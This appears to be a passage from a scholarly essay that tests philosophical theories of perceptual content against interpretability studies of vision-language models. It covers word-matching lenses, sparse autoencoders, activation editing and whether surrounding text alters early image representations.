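Researchers can compare an image token, at the connector's output or in the first layers of the language model, with the vectors the model uses for words. In an image of a red bicycle, the bicycle's tokens may lie closest to "bicycle", to "red", or to nothing recognizable. A close match would suggest that the image representation is already organized somewhat like language at that stage. It would not show that the organization came from language, since visual and text representations might each reflect the same structure in the world.

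To test whether image representations are insulated from surrounding text, researchers give the model the same photograph after "This is a mural" and after "This is a street" and measure whether the image vectors differ. The test is informative only if the image tokens can attend to the text, so it doesn't work on LLaVA when the image comes first.

To test for an **origin in language training**, researchers would ideally train the same encoder twice on the same images, once with captions and once without. Any conceptual structure that appears only with captions comes at least partly from language. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 is a less controlled test because they also differ in their training images and methods.

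The test for **detail beyond what the model reports** is the experiment with the bicycle in red₂₇ and red₂₉, with a control task to check the probe.

For **recombination**, researchers can do arithmetic with activations. They take the difference between a red and a blue bicycle and add it to a blue door:

**h**(blue door) + [**h**(red bicycle) − **h**(blue bicycle)]

Then they let the model continue from there. If it now describes a red door, the two objects may share a reusable part for "red". One success is weak evidence, because if the part is reusable, the same difference should also work for walls and cars, and in other parts of the image. If it does, that would also suggest that later layers treat "red" the same way whatever it is combined with.

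| Test | Sellars: early vectors picture the scene | McDowell: concepts are already at work | Evans, Peacocke and Heck: content without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with word meanings | Not needed early; expected where the model forms its answer | Expected early on the 1994 view; on the 2008 view, features bound together as one object are enough | Weak early; vectors mainly follow surfaces, places and shades |
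| Insulation from surrounding text | Either result; pictures can include the results of inference | Either result; an illusion can persist against belief | Müller expects insulation; others can allow text a causal influence |
| Origin in language training | Either result; a map can be learned with or without words | Learning language should change what early vectors contain | Basic content about space and color should appear without text |
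| Detail beyond what the model reports | Expected; a map can hold more than anyone asserts | Only detail the model could still single out, as in "that shade" | Expected, including detail it can't single out in any way |
| Recombination | Reusable parts, as on a map; inferential use comes later | Expected early, and in a form ready for judgement | Limited early, perhaps to arrangements in space |

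The insulation test separates the views least, because two of the three are compatible with either result. McDowell and the defenders of nonconceptual content disagree most about unreported detail, which is relevant to the state view, and about recombination, which is relevant to the content view.

The table has no column for the inferentialist skeptic because none of these results would show that a model is answerable for its statements. But the recombination test still matters to the skeptic. If no layer of a model passed it, the model would lack even a functional counterpart of concepts, and the skeptic's conclusion would hold without appeal to commitments and entitlements.

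## Whether image tokens already match word meanings on arrival

The first of the five tests compares image tokens with the vectors a language model uses for words, and researchers who have run versions of it disagree. Two groups each joined frozen image encoders to frozen language models and trained only the connector. One found that image tokens come to resemble text about two thirds of the way through the language model, while the other found that most already resemble fitting words when they leave the connector, before the language model processes them.

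### A dictionary built from text

The late match is the finding of Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that describe an activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, called features. The list is typically 10 to 100 times as long as the activation, according to Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. In the basic version, the network turns an activation **x** into a list **z** of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

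**z** = ReLU(**W**₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = **W**₂**z** + **b**₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σₖ |*z*ₖ|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes switching on many features, so the network learns to use only a few. After training on text, one feature may respond to passages about bicycles and another to brickwork. A language model then writes a short description of each feature.

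The public collection Gemma Scope provides such autoencoders for every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Venhoff and colleagues had to freeze the language model to use these autoencoders unchanged. They also froze CLIP and trained a single linear map between the two models. The resulting model did about as well as the first LLaVA on several benchmarks.

They then measured, at each layer, the error in reconstructing image tokens from the text features and the fraction of features that were active. If image tokens are like text, both numbers should be low. They also checked the features' descriptions against the images, after discarding every feature that responded to more than 5 percent of their images or to more than 0.5 percent of the text used to produce the descriptions. For each image, they took the three remaining features that responded most strongly anywhere in it and asked GPT-4o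 whether any of their descriptions matched something in the picture. For comparison, they gave the language model the same information in writing. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that CLIP's output and the early layers of the language model are fundamentally misaligned, but their reconstruction results support a narrower claim. The autoencoders learned to rebuild text vectors, so a large error shows that an image token as a whole lies outside the region where text vectors usually lie, though part of it could still match a word.

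Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence in two sizes of Gemma 2, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the image tokens did not come to fit the text features at any depth. LLaMA could still answer questions about pictures, so a language model can evidently use image tokens that don't fit its text features. When the researchers added the reconstruction error to the connector's training objective, the fit was good from the first layer in every model. LLaMA also improved on most benchmarks, though the smallest Gemma generally got slightly worse. An early fit is possible, but ordinary training doesn't directly encourage one, because it rewards the connector only for leading to the right words in the output.

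### Words in context as labels

Krojer and colleagues suspected that older lenses compared image tokens with the wrong vectors. The logit lens uses the vectors for a model's output words, and another method, which they call EmbeddingLens, uses the vectors for its input words. In both methods, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "frame" has the same vector in "bicycle frame" and "picture frame".

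Their own method, LatentLens, compares image tokens with words in context. They ran about three million short captions through the language model and stored the vectors of the words at eight different layers, keeping at most twenty per vocabulary entry at each layer. To label an image token **h**, they compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector **w**,

cos(**h**, **w**) = (**h** · **w**) / (‖**h**‖ ‖**w**‖)

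which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The five most similar words become the labels. A label can come from any of the eight layers, whichever layer the image token is from.

GPT-5 then judged the labels, using the picture with a red box around the patch and its neighbors. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one of the five words fit. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68 percent of tokens were interpretable. With the same judge, the figure was 32 percent for EmbeddingLens and 24 percent for the logit lens.

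To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labeled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it in 84.4 percent of them. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p* is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They report κ = 0.68, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement in about half the cases. This κ is respectable for such a vague question, but it shows only that people and GPT-5 apply the standard similarly, and the standard is lenient. One word in five is enough, and the word may name something elsewhere in the picture, so a patch of bare wall can pass with the label "bicycle".

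Two other results suggest how many tokens would pass without a real match. After only 100 steps of training the connector, when it could hardly have learned anything, about 12 percent passed. When a connector was instead trained to classify whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the image, interpretability fell from 72 to 38 percent. The labels that still passed were a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside", so words like these can get nearly 40 percent of tokens past the judge.

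In two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, only 33 to 35 percent of tokens passed, no better than the connector with the bland words. Size alone can't be the reason, because Molmo-72B reached 78 percent.

### Why the nearest words come from the middle layers

When image tokens enter the language model, the stored words they most resemble usually come from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. In one combination, Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the closest words came from layer 16 no matter which layer the image token was from.

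A likely explanation is that a word has to pass through several layers before its vector reflects its sentence. Until then, the vector for "frame" can't show which kind of frame is meant. The patch on the bicycle's frame has been through 24 layers of CLIP, so its vector reflects the wheels and handlebars before it reaches the language model. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, likewise found that text tokens enter the language model with much less semantic content than image tokens do.

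Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They compared the lengths of image vectors with those of the language model's own vectors and found the best fit in the middle layers. They could also insert image tokens directly into a middle layer without harming performance. (They call these tokens "pre-linguistic", by which they mean that the language model can use them with little further translation.)

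*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite view, concluding that the language model actively translates images into text. It compares image tokens with the vectors for single words. The nearest words fit badly at the input, but at the output they often describe the image patch. Krojer and colleagues can explain the poor fit at the input, since vectors for words without context are a bad reference for image tokens that already carry plenty of context.

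Whether the language model then translates image tokens into words seems to depend on how it was trained. In the models that Krojer and colleagues built around frozen language models, image tokens barely change. Their similarity to their own input often stays above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while that of text tokens often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity of image tokens falls from 0.96 to 0.10, though this change may not be translation into words.

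### Pictures made to match a word

A third method works in reverse, from a word to a picture. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words to isolate what is distinctive about "Jupiter". They then adjusted a plain gray image step by step until its representation at that layer, minus the gray image's average, pointed in a similar direction to the word's adjusted vector. They asked GPT-5 what the resulting picture showed. If it recognized Jupiter, the word's vector must have contained information about how Jupiter looks.

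When the question named the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, half of the activities and 70 percent of the seasons at layer 1. Guessing among the four seasons would be right 25 percent of the time. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognizable. Pictures for famous people and nationalities failed at every layer. Some of the successful pictures contained the written word itself, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. Those pictures show that the model links written text in images to words, which is a narrower skill than linking a thing's appearance to its name.

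A smaller test partly addresses whether the findings from artificial pictures extend to photographs. With 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges, the vector for "apple" was more similar to the apples and the vector for "orange" to the oranges, from the first layer on. The pattern broke down around layers 15 to 22, where the vectors for both words were more similar to white noise than to any photograph of fruit. The synthesized pictures became unrecognizable in about the same layers. InternVL 3 8B, another model tested, had no such gap.

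A failure with this method is weaker evidence than a success, because the search for a picture may have gone wrong. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their numbers as a lower bound.

### A lens made from the heads that read

Language models split the attention in each layer among several *heads*, each with its own weights and matrices. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the heads that read text in images. The researchers placed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and ranked the heads by how strongly each one's output favored the correct word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10 percent with average values, the models could no longer read. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

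These heads also influence the model's output. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers".

A head does two things to a vector it attends to. One matrix, **W**ᵥ, selects what to take from it, and another, **W**ₒ, determines what the head adds to the model's running computation. Feucht and colleagues multiplied these two matrices for each of the selected heads and added up the results:

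**L** = Σ **W**ₒ**W**ᵥ

For any image token **h**, the vector **Lh** approximates the combined output of all these heads if they attended only to that token. The *verbalization lens* applies the logit lens to **Lh** to get words. It returned fitting words from layer 0, where the plain logit lens returned mostly noise. It also detected almost perfectly, at every layer, whether a photograph contained a given object. It was much worse at locating the object, and only slightly better than the plain logit lens.

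The new lens also helps explain one of the two weak results for larger models. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, it scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens with the same kind of judge. So the image tokens in that model do match words, but LatentLens did not detect the match.

Since the model itself uses these heads, the lens has a better claim than an ordinary probe to show what is there for the model. Feucht and colleagues tested this by editing. They ran the lens backwards to obtain a vector **v** for a word, using an approximate inverse of **L** that ignores its weakest directions. To replace an ant with an iPod, they changed every image token at every layer as follows:

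λ = (**h** · **v**ₐₙₜ) / ‖**v**ₐₙₜ‖²

**h** → **h** − λ**v**ₐₙₜ + αλ**v**ᵢₚₒ𝒹

The number λ measures how much "ant" a token contains. If a token contains none, λ is close to zero and the edit barely changes it. The constant α sets the strength of the new concept, and the edit works best when α is well above 1, such as 4.

Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, "a classic model with glossy, reddish-brown finish", which was the finish of the ant it replaced. In another picture, a tractor was changed to a revolver, and Qwen3-VL-8B accounted for the remaining wheels, license plate and driver by describing a surreal revolver modified to look like a car. On 256 photographs with randomly chosen replacements, these edits worked better than edits with the plain vectors for output words.

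This is good evidence for a limited kind of recombination. The vector for "iPod" was the same wherever it was added, so it is a reusable part, and the model could combine it with a color and a texture that it had been attributing to an ant. In the simplest case an image token would have the form

**h** = **s**(kind of thing) + **p**(color, texture, place)

and the edit would change **s** while leaving **p** alone. The separation isn't always so clean. When the researchers replaced a pineapple on a plate with a washer, the model described the washer as white, which is hardly the color of a pineapple (though the plate was white too). When they replaced a hare with a cucumber, it described a "Snowshoe cucumber". The first half of "snowshoe hare" had survived, which suggests that the edit sometimes swaps a word more than a kind of thing.

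The model also gave the cucumber's Latin name, *Cucumis sativus*. This doesn't show success on the inference test, because once the model has written "cucumber", it can produce the Latin name from that word alone. A better test would ask a question that the model can answer without naming the object, such as whether the thing on the stem can play music.

Feucht and colleagues edited every layer at once, and the heads they used are mostly in late layers. Their edits show that the model uses this part of an image token at some layer, but not that the first layers use it. Editing only the connector's output would be more informative about whether image tokens match word meanings on arrival.

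### Part of a token and the whole token

| | Image tokens compared with | What counts as a match | Earliest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features of the same layer | Low error, few features, fitting descriptions | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in captions, from eight layers | One fitting word among five | Connector's output |
| Wybitul and colleagues | One word at the same layer, averages subtracted | Another model recognizes the synthesized picture | Layer 1, the earliest tested |
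| Feucht and colleagues | Output words, by way of the reading heads | A fitting word receives high probability | Connector's output |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. The reconstruction error measures how closely an image token as a whole resembles a text vector, while the three methods that find an early match test whether some part of the token points towards a fitting word.

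Suppose every image token shares a component **m** that text vectors lack, and the rest of the token distinguishes one patch from another. If **m** is ten times as long as the rest, the image token for a bicycle is far from the word "bicycle", even when their distinguishing parts are identical. Subtracting the image and text averages, as Wybitul and colleagues did, makes the two coincide. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which image tokens already have a rich semantic structure in the early layers, but image and text vectors occupy separate narrow cones that merge only towards the end.

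Krojer and colleagues also found that image token vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, but the error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² grows with its square, so a token ten times as long has a hundred times the error for the same proportional mismatch. This may explain why two studies of similar model pairings reached such different results. Kravets and colleagues found no fit with text features at any depth with DINOv2 and LLaMA-3.1-8B, while Krojer and colleagues judged 77 percent of tokens interpretable with DINOv2 and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.

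The editing results support the same conclusion. Kravets and colleagues tried to replace objects by adding the directions of text features to the relevant image tokens. This fully succeeded in 59 of 100 cases with their specially trained connector and DINOv2, but in only 3 with an ordinary connector. Feucht and colleagues needed no special training because they used directions that the model's heads already read. So ordinary image tokens seem to match the language model's word meanings in some directions but not in others.

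The results for Gemma also conflict less than they seem to. Layer 18 of 26 is 69 percent of the way through Gemma 2. In Gemma 3, the synthesized pictures are unrecognizable at layers 15 and 20 of 34, but some categories partly recover at layer 25, 74 percent of the way through. Both studies therefore find a poor match in the middle layers and a better one later, though they disagree about the early layers.

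Some of that disagreement remains. Venhoff and colleagues also found that few descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture in early layers, and this measure does test for a match in part of the token. Very long vectors could activate so many irrelevant features that the matching ones never reach the top three, even after the most common features are discarded, but nobody has shown that this happened. Someone could check by subtracting the average image token, rescaling the rest to the length of a text vector, and running the autoencoders again. If the descriptions still didn't match the picture, the disagreement would be real.

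### What a lens made of words leaves out

LatentLens returns five words for any vector, including one made of random numbers. The token for the bicycle's frame might also encode the exact shade of red, the slant of the tube and the roughness of the brick behind it, in forms that don't resemble any word. LatentLens could return the same five words whether or not the token encoded these details. A follower of Evans can therefore accept every successful label and still hold that most of what the token encodes has no counterpart in words. This is the most serious objection to treating the early match as evidence that concepts shape the whole image token.

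An image token **h** has one part that lies along its best-matching word vector **w** and a remainder at right angles to it. The part along **w** makes up cos²(**h**, **w**) of the token's squared length. For LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 with CLIP, Krojer and colleagues found that the best similarities at layer 16 fall into two clusters, at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. Squaring these gives 2 to 4 percent and 12 to 16 percent, so even in the higher cluster, a single word accounts for less than a sixth of the token's squared length.

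Some of the rest surely matches other words. Fan and colleagues squeezed objects and text into single patches and found that one token can encode an object's identity, color and shape, as well as written characters. But the number of words has to be limited, or the test becomes meaningless. With 3,840 sufficiently different word vectors, one can write any vector of 3,840 numbers, even noise, as a weighted sum of words.

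*When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) calculates what a limited number could achieve at best. If *k* text vectors span a space, the share of the visual information inside that space is at most

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where σ₁², σ₂² and so on measure how much of the variation among image tokens lies along each of their main directions, in decreasing order. By this calculation, the top 30 directions usually cover 40 to 70 percent. Thirty words would leave at least 30 to 60 percent uncovered, and real words would do worse, since they won't line up perfectly with those directions.

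A large remainder may have no content, however. It could be the component that all image tokens share, or noise. Fan and colleagues found that about 40 percent of image tokens are nearly the same whatever the picture shows, and that removing them does no harm. When a lens returns gibberish for one of these tokens, the token probably has no content that the lens failed to read.

The words LatentLens returns give some reason to take the objection seriously. Nearly half are nouns, while color words make up 5 to 6 percent in early layers and words for shape and texture less than 1 percent each. Peacocke's scenario content consists of surfaces, shapes and shades, so few of the returned words describe it. Fan and colleagues' results on color and shape suggest that image tokens contain more of this content than those percentages indicate. Krojer and colleagues point out that their captions mostly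 name objects, which may explain why words for it are rare.

Training a sparse autoencoder on image and text tokens together might avoid the problem, because it could then learn features that no text activates. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained one on LLaVA-1.5 and found that pictures of a thing and questions about it activate many of the same features. But they took the features for the pictures from LLaVA's written replies, so the overlap may come from the text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one on both kinds of token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, its features scored 0.869 for text but only 0.492 for images on a measure of how consistently a feature responds to one sort of thing. For example, a feature for a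 park bench might also respond to grass. Liao and colleagues improved on this by grouping neighboring patches, but they still had a model describe the features in words.

A proper control would separate the part of a token that words can capture from the part they can't, and then test both. Researchers could first find out how many word vectors it takes to rebuild ordinary text tokens well, say twenty. They would then approximate each image token with at most twenty words, after removing the component that all image tokens share:

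**h** − **m** = **t** + **r**

Here **t** is the sum of words and **r** is the remainder. Next they would train a probe on **r** to tell the bicycle in red₂₇ from the one in red₂₉, using randomly assigned labels as a check on the probe. If the probe could tell them apart, that would show that **r** carries detail that the twenty words miss.

The last step is to run the model on only **m** + **t**, leaving out **r**, and ask it what the picture shows and whether two shades match. For comparison, the researchers would instead remove an equally large random part of each token. If removing **r** does no more harm than that on either question, the objection loses most of its force, because what the words leave out doesn't affect the model's answers, at least to these questions. If the model can still name the bicycle but can no longer match the shades, it was using something that no short list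 of words captures. McDowell could reply that the model could single out "that shade" all along, so the shade was within reach of its concepts. But he could no longer cite a successful word label as evidence for this.

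## Whether early processing is insulated from the words around it

The insulation test measures whether the text before a photograph changes a model's image vectors. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about whether people's beliefs similarly change what they see, or only what they conclude from it. For example, if a woman believes that a bicycle on a wall is only painted there, her belief might change how it looks to her, or only whether she concludes that the bicycle is real.

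### Modules, early vision and Block's border

In the 1950s Jerome Bruner's New Look movement in psychology held that expectations shape perception itself. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, describes this as the view that perceiving is like doing science, because the perceiver collects partial clues and infers what is there. Jerry Fodor opposed it in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). As Müller explains, Fodor held that "input systems" stand between the sense organs and the central processes that form beliefs. These systems are modules: innate, fast, specialized and above all encapsulated, which means they can't draw on what the person believes. Part of the evidence was that illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines persist even when the person knows the truth.

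Pylyshyn defended encapsulation for only one part of vision, early vision. On his view, knowledge can direct a person's attention beforehand and affect how she identifies things afterwards, but it can't change what early vision computes from a given input. A commentary, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), replied that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one most New Look-style theories are about.

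In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block accepts that beliefs can affect perception, but argues that perception still differs in kind from cognition because of its format. On his view, perception is always iconic (roughly, picture-like), nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while cognition need not be any of these. Part of his evidence comes from infants. They look longer at a color that differs from the rest of a display, so they see colors, but they don't learn regularities about colors or notice when an object changes color. Block concludes that infants see colors before they can think about them.

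Gross explains in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* that Block identifies perception by signatures such as adaptation and illusory contours, and uses perception's format to explain why these signatures tend to occur together. Jacob Beck objects in *Between Perception and Thought* that some thinking has the same format as some perception. Imagining whether a sofa would fit through a door is a plausible example. Beck would distinguish perception from thought by its dependence on a present stimulus. Christopher Hill also argues in *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) that large parts of cognition rely on iconic representations.

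If Block is right, a model's image vectors could change with the surrounding words and still be nonconceptual. In their review, *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, Chaz Firestone and Ian Phillips ask whether his signatures apply to artificial systems at all.

### Illusions that survive the truth

Fodor's evidence from illusions has a counterpart in models. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the elements that cause the illusion, and others removed them. Sonnet, with thinking mode on, was told, for example, that two lines were equal and then asked which one looked longer. When it named a side, it named the illusory one 85 percent of the time. When asked which line was *actually* longer, it gave the illusory answer less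 than 1 percent of the time.

This resembles what people do, but Watanabe points out that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. Some of the controls support this. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. People stop seeing it when the notches are turned outward, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90 percent of the time. Also, if the drawing comes before the text and the model uses causal masking, the true statement can't affect the image tokens, so the persistence of the illusion would not be evidence of how the model had learned to see.

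### Insulation by design

Many multimodal models pass the insulation test automatically when the question comes after the image, because neither the encoder nor the image tokens have access to the question. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. When they swapped the prompt after an image, no image vector changed at any layer. When they put the prompt first, swapping it changed some values in the deeper layers' image vectors by up to 155.7.

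The zero follows from the order of the input, so it would be the same whether the vectors contained raw colors or finished descriptions. Some engineers consider it a defect that image tokens can't attend to later text, and *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) proposes a different attention pattern to fix this. Testing whether a model *learns* to insulate its early vision requires a model whose image tokens can attend to text from the first layer and that has no separate encoder to process the image beforehand. Gemma-4 12B meets both conditions when the text comes first.

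### Twelve layers that barely respond to the caption

Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma-4 12B 797 photographs, each with blank text, with its own caption, and with captions belonging to other photographs. They compared the resulting image vectors using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let **x**ᵢ be the vector for input *i* in one condition and **y**ᵢ its vector in the other, after subtracting each condition's average. In the linear version,

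CKA = Σᵢⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ)(**y**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ) / √( Σᵢⱼ (**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ (**y**ᵢ · **y**ⱼ)² )

The product **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ measures how similar inputs *i* and *j* are within one condition. CKA is 1 if the captions leave the pattern of similarities unchanged, apart from its scale, and near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Like Churchland's comparison of distances, CKA doesn't require the axes of the two spaces to match.

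The similarity stayed close to 1 up to layer 12 of 48 and then fell rapidly. The results for speech were similar. For 1,000 recordings, Harwath and colleagues replaced a neutral text with an instruction to transcribe the speech or identify the emotion, or replaced a plain gradient image with a photograph. The similarity of the audio vectors remained well above 0.9 up to layer 12 and then declined gradually.

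In Inkling-Small, which has 42 layers, image vectors hardly changed up to layer 10 and were only slightly sensitive to the text after that. Its audio vectors stayed nearly constant until the last layer, apart from a small dip at layer 14.

High similarity doesn't show whether the model needs the small differences that remain. Harwath and colleagues therefore applied their version of activation patching to 1,142 questions from OmniBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and a sound. Their method processes the text, image and audio separately up to some layer *L*, then joins them. They replaced the missing inputs with padding, so every token kept its position.

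When all inputs were processed together from the start, Gemma answered 40.4 percent of questions correctly and Inkling 43.8 percent. Keeping the inputs separate and joining them at any layer up to 12 made little difference. When they were joined later, Gemma fell to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and Inkling to about 37 percent. So the early layers of both models can process each input alone without noticeably reducing accuracy, at least on these questions. A small benefit from earlier mixing could have gone undetected, because Gemma starts only 15 points above chance and a score of 40 percent on 1,142 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

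Text hardly affects Inkling's image and audio vectors at any depth, yet it matters when the inputs are joined. Harwath and colleagues found the explanation in the *boundary tokens*, which mark where one kind of input ends and another begins. After layer 12, these tokens differed sharply between joint and separate processing, while the vectors for the image, sound and question stayed similar. Inkling seems to combine its inputs mainly at the boundaries, which a researcher who examined only the image tokens would have missed.

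Harwath and colleagues call the early layers "implicit encoders". The term fits a finding by Chen and colleagues that image tokens move away from their starting values much earlier in their encoder-free models than in models with an encoder, whereas text tokens change at about the same pace in both. For sound, Harwath and colleagues also separated out the implicit encoder by training small networks to reproduce Gemma's first 12 layers on audio. One network with about 7 percent of the parameters kept most of the performance on speech tasks.

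### What a similarity near 1 can hide

CKA subtracts each condition's average before comparing conditions. If "This is a mural" added the same vector to every image, CKA would still be exactly 1, although later layers could use the added vector. This weakens the speech experiment, in which every recording received the same instruction. It also weakens the comparison with wrong captions. Harwath and colleagues averaged each photograph's vectors over 60 captions in that comparison, which would largely cancel the effects of particular captions, and CKA's subtraction would remove any shift common to all photographs. Using each photograph's own caption is a better test, but a correct caption mostly repeats what the picture shows.

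CKA can also stay high when one distinction is lost. Suppose the image vectors vary equally along 100 directions, and one of these encodes whether a thing is real or painted. If a caption erased that direction, CKA would fall only to √(99/100), or about 0.995. In practice the vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and CKA gives the high-variance directions extra weight, so erasing a low-variance direction would lower it even less.

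The OmniBench experiment partly addresses this worry because it measures the effect on the model's answers. But its questions require combining a picture with a sound, and they weren't chosen so that the text would help the model see something in the picture. The caption experiment used photographs without a question that would make some parts of the image more relevant than others.

### Questions that change image vectors

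Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed a question before the image in two models with vision encoders, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. For example, the question might ask how many shapes are red, and the image might show a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. They trained a linear probe on each object's image tokens to detect whether the question was about that object. The probe's accuracy was near chance (50 percent) in the early layers of the language model and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the preceding text was empty or only described shapes, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the probe was detecting an effect of the question.

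The model also uses this mark. Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's vectors when the question was about that object and when it wasn't, then added that difference to another object's vectors. After this edit, the model could answer "2" when asked how many green shapes were in a picture that had only one. The edits changed about 60 percent of previously correct answers in the counting task and nearly all of them in the other two tasks, which asked whether a shape was present or what was beside it. Marks taken from simple drawings also worked on photographs.

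In later layers, the question strengthened the attributes it mentioned. "Focus on the shape of each object" increased the shape component of the image tokens much more than the color component, and a prompt about color did the reverse. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens to prevent further change, the model became less confident in the right answer.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured the cosine similarity between each image token in a full prompt and the same token when Qwen3-VL-8B received only the image. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91, and the standard system instructions at the start of the prompt accounted for the difference from 1. With the question before the image, the average was 0.86, and the most affected patches had a similarity of 0.62. The instructions changed the average token more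 than the question did, but the question's effect was concentrated in certain patches. The question also changed the words that a logit lens returned at some patches, for example from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase" when the question was whether an adult was chasing a child.

Putting the question before the image doesn't necessarily help. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about pictures, from 35.1 to 27.0 percent. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the drop to the distance between the question and the answer, which makes the model attend less to the question when it answers. Repeating the question after the image recovers most of the loss.

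The content of text placed before an image affects the model's image vectors, though usually only slightly. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested the vectors themselves rather than the model's answers. They put relevant text before the image in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and used the vectors to match parts of objects or to divide a picture into regions. Most scores rose by less than a point, for instance from 64.8 to 65.3. The largest gain was on pictures of highways at night, where text saying what kind of scene it was raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. Text about a different kind of scene lowered the score from 63.4 to 62.1, and an unrelated sentence about croissants lowered it to 63.2.

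These studies mostly place the influence of text in the middle and late layers. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern from activation patching. Before layer 17, copying activations from an image-first run into a question-first run did little to correct the model's mistakes. It worked well only in a narrow band of middle layers.

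Song and colleagues' probe is more sensitive than CKA to a single relevant change and would be the natural next test for Gemma-4 12B. Researchers would show the model each photograph after "This is a mural" and after "This is a street", then train a probe on the image tokens at each layer to tell which sentence preceded the photograph. If the probe stayed at chance on new photographs up to layer 12, the case for early insulation would be much stronger. If it succeeded at layer 3, researchers could swap the image tokens at that layer between the two runs and see whether the model's answers changed.

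### An insulated stage can still deliver categories

Even perfect insulation from the current text wouldn't show that the early layers lack concepts. CLIP never receives the user's words, yet many of its vectors already match fitting words when they leave the connector. Fodor himself suggested that the visual module outputs "basic categories", such as *dog* rather than *poodle* or *mammal*. He took these to be the most abstract categories whose members look alike.

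To test what Gemma's insulated layers produce, Harwath and colleagues compared the image vectors from layer 10, which did best overall among the first 12, with those from two dedicated encoders. The first three rows of the table show how accurately a classifier trained on the vectors names the category. For the last two rows, an algorithm groups the vectors without labels, and the score measures how well the groups match the real categories.

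| Task | Gemma-4 12B, layer 10 | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming textures | 71.9 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Naming land use in satellite images | 83.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Naming breeds of cats and dogs | 53.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Grouping 15 breeds of dog | 50.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Grouping 200 varied categories (TinyImageNet) | 59.3 | 59.8 | 74.3 |

Gemma's layer 10 groups varied categories about as well as SigLIP 2 but separates breeds far worse, which fits Fodor's suggestion fairly well. However, this is an inference from a few benchmarks, and telling breeds apart may just depend on details that Gemma's large patches make hard to extract.

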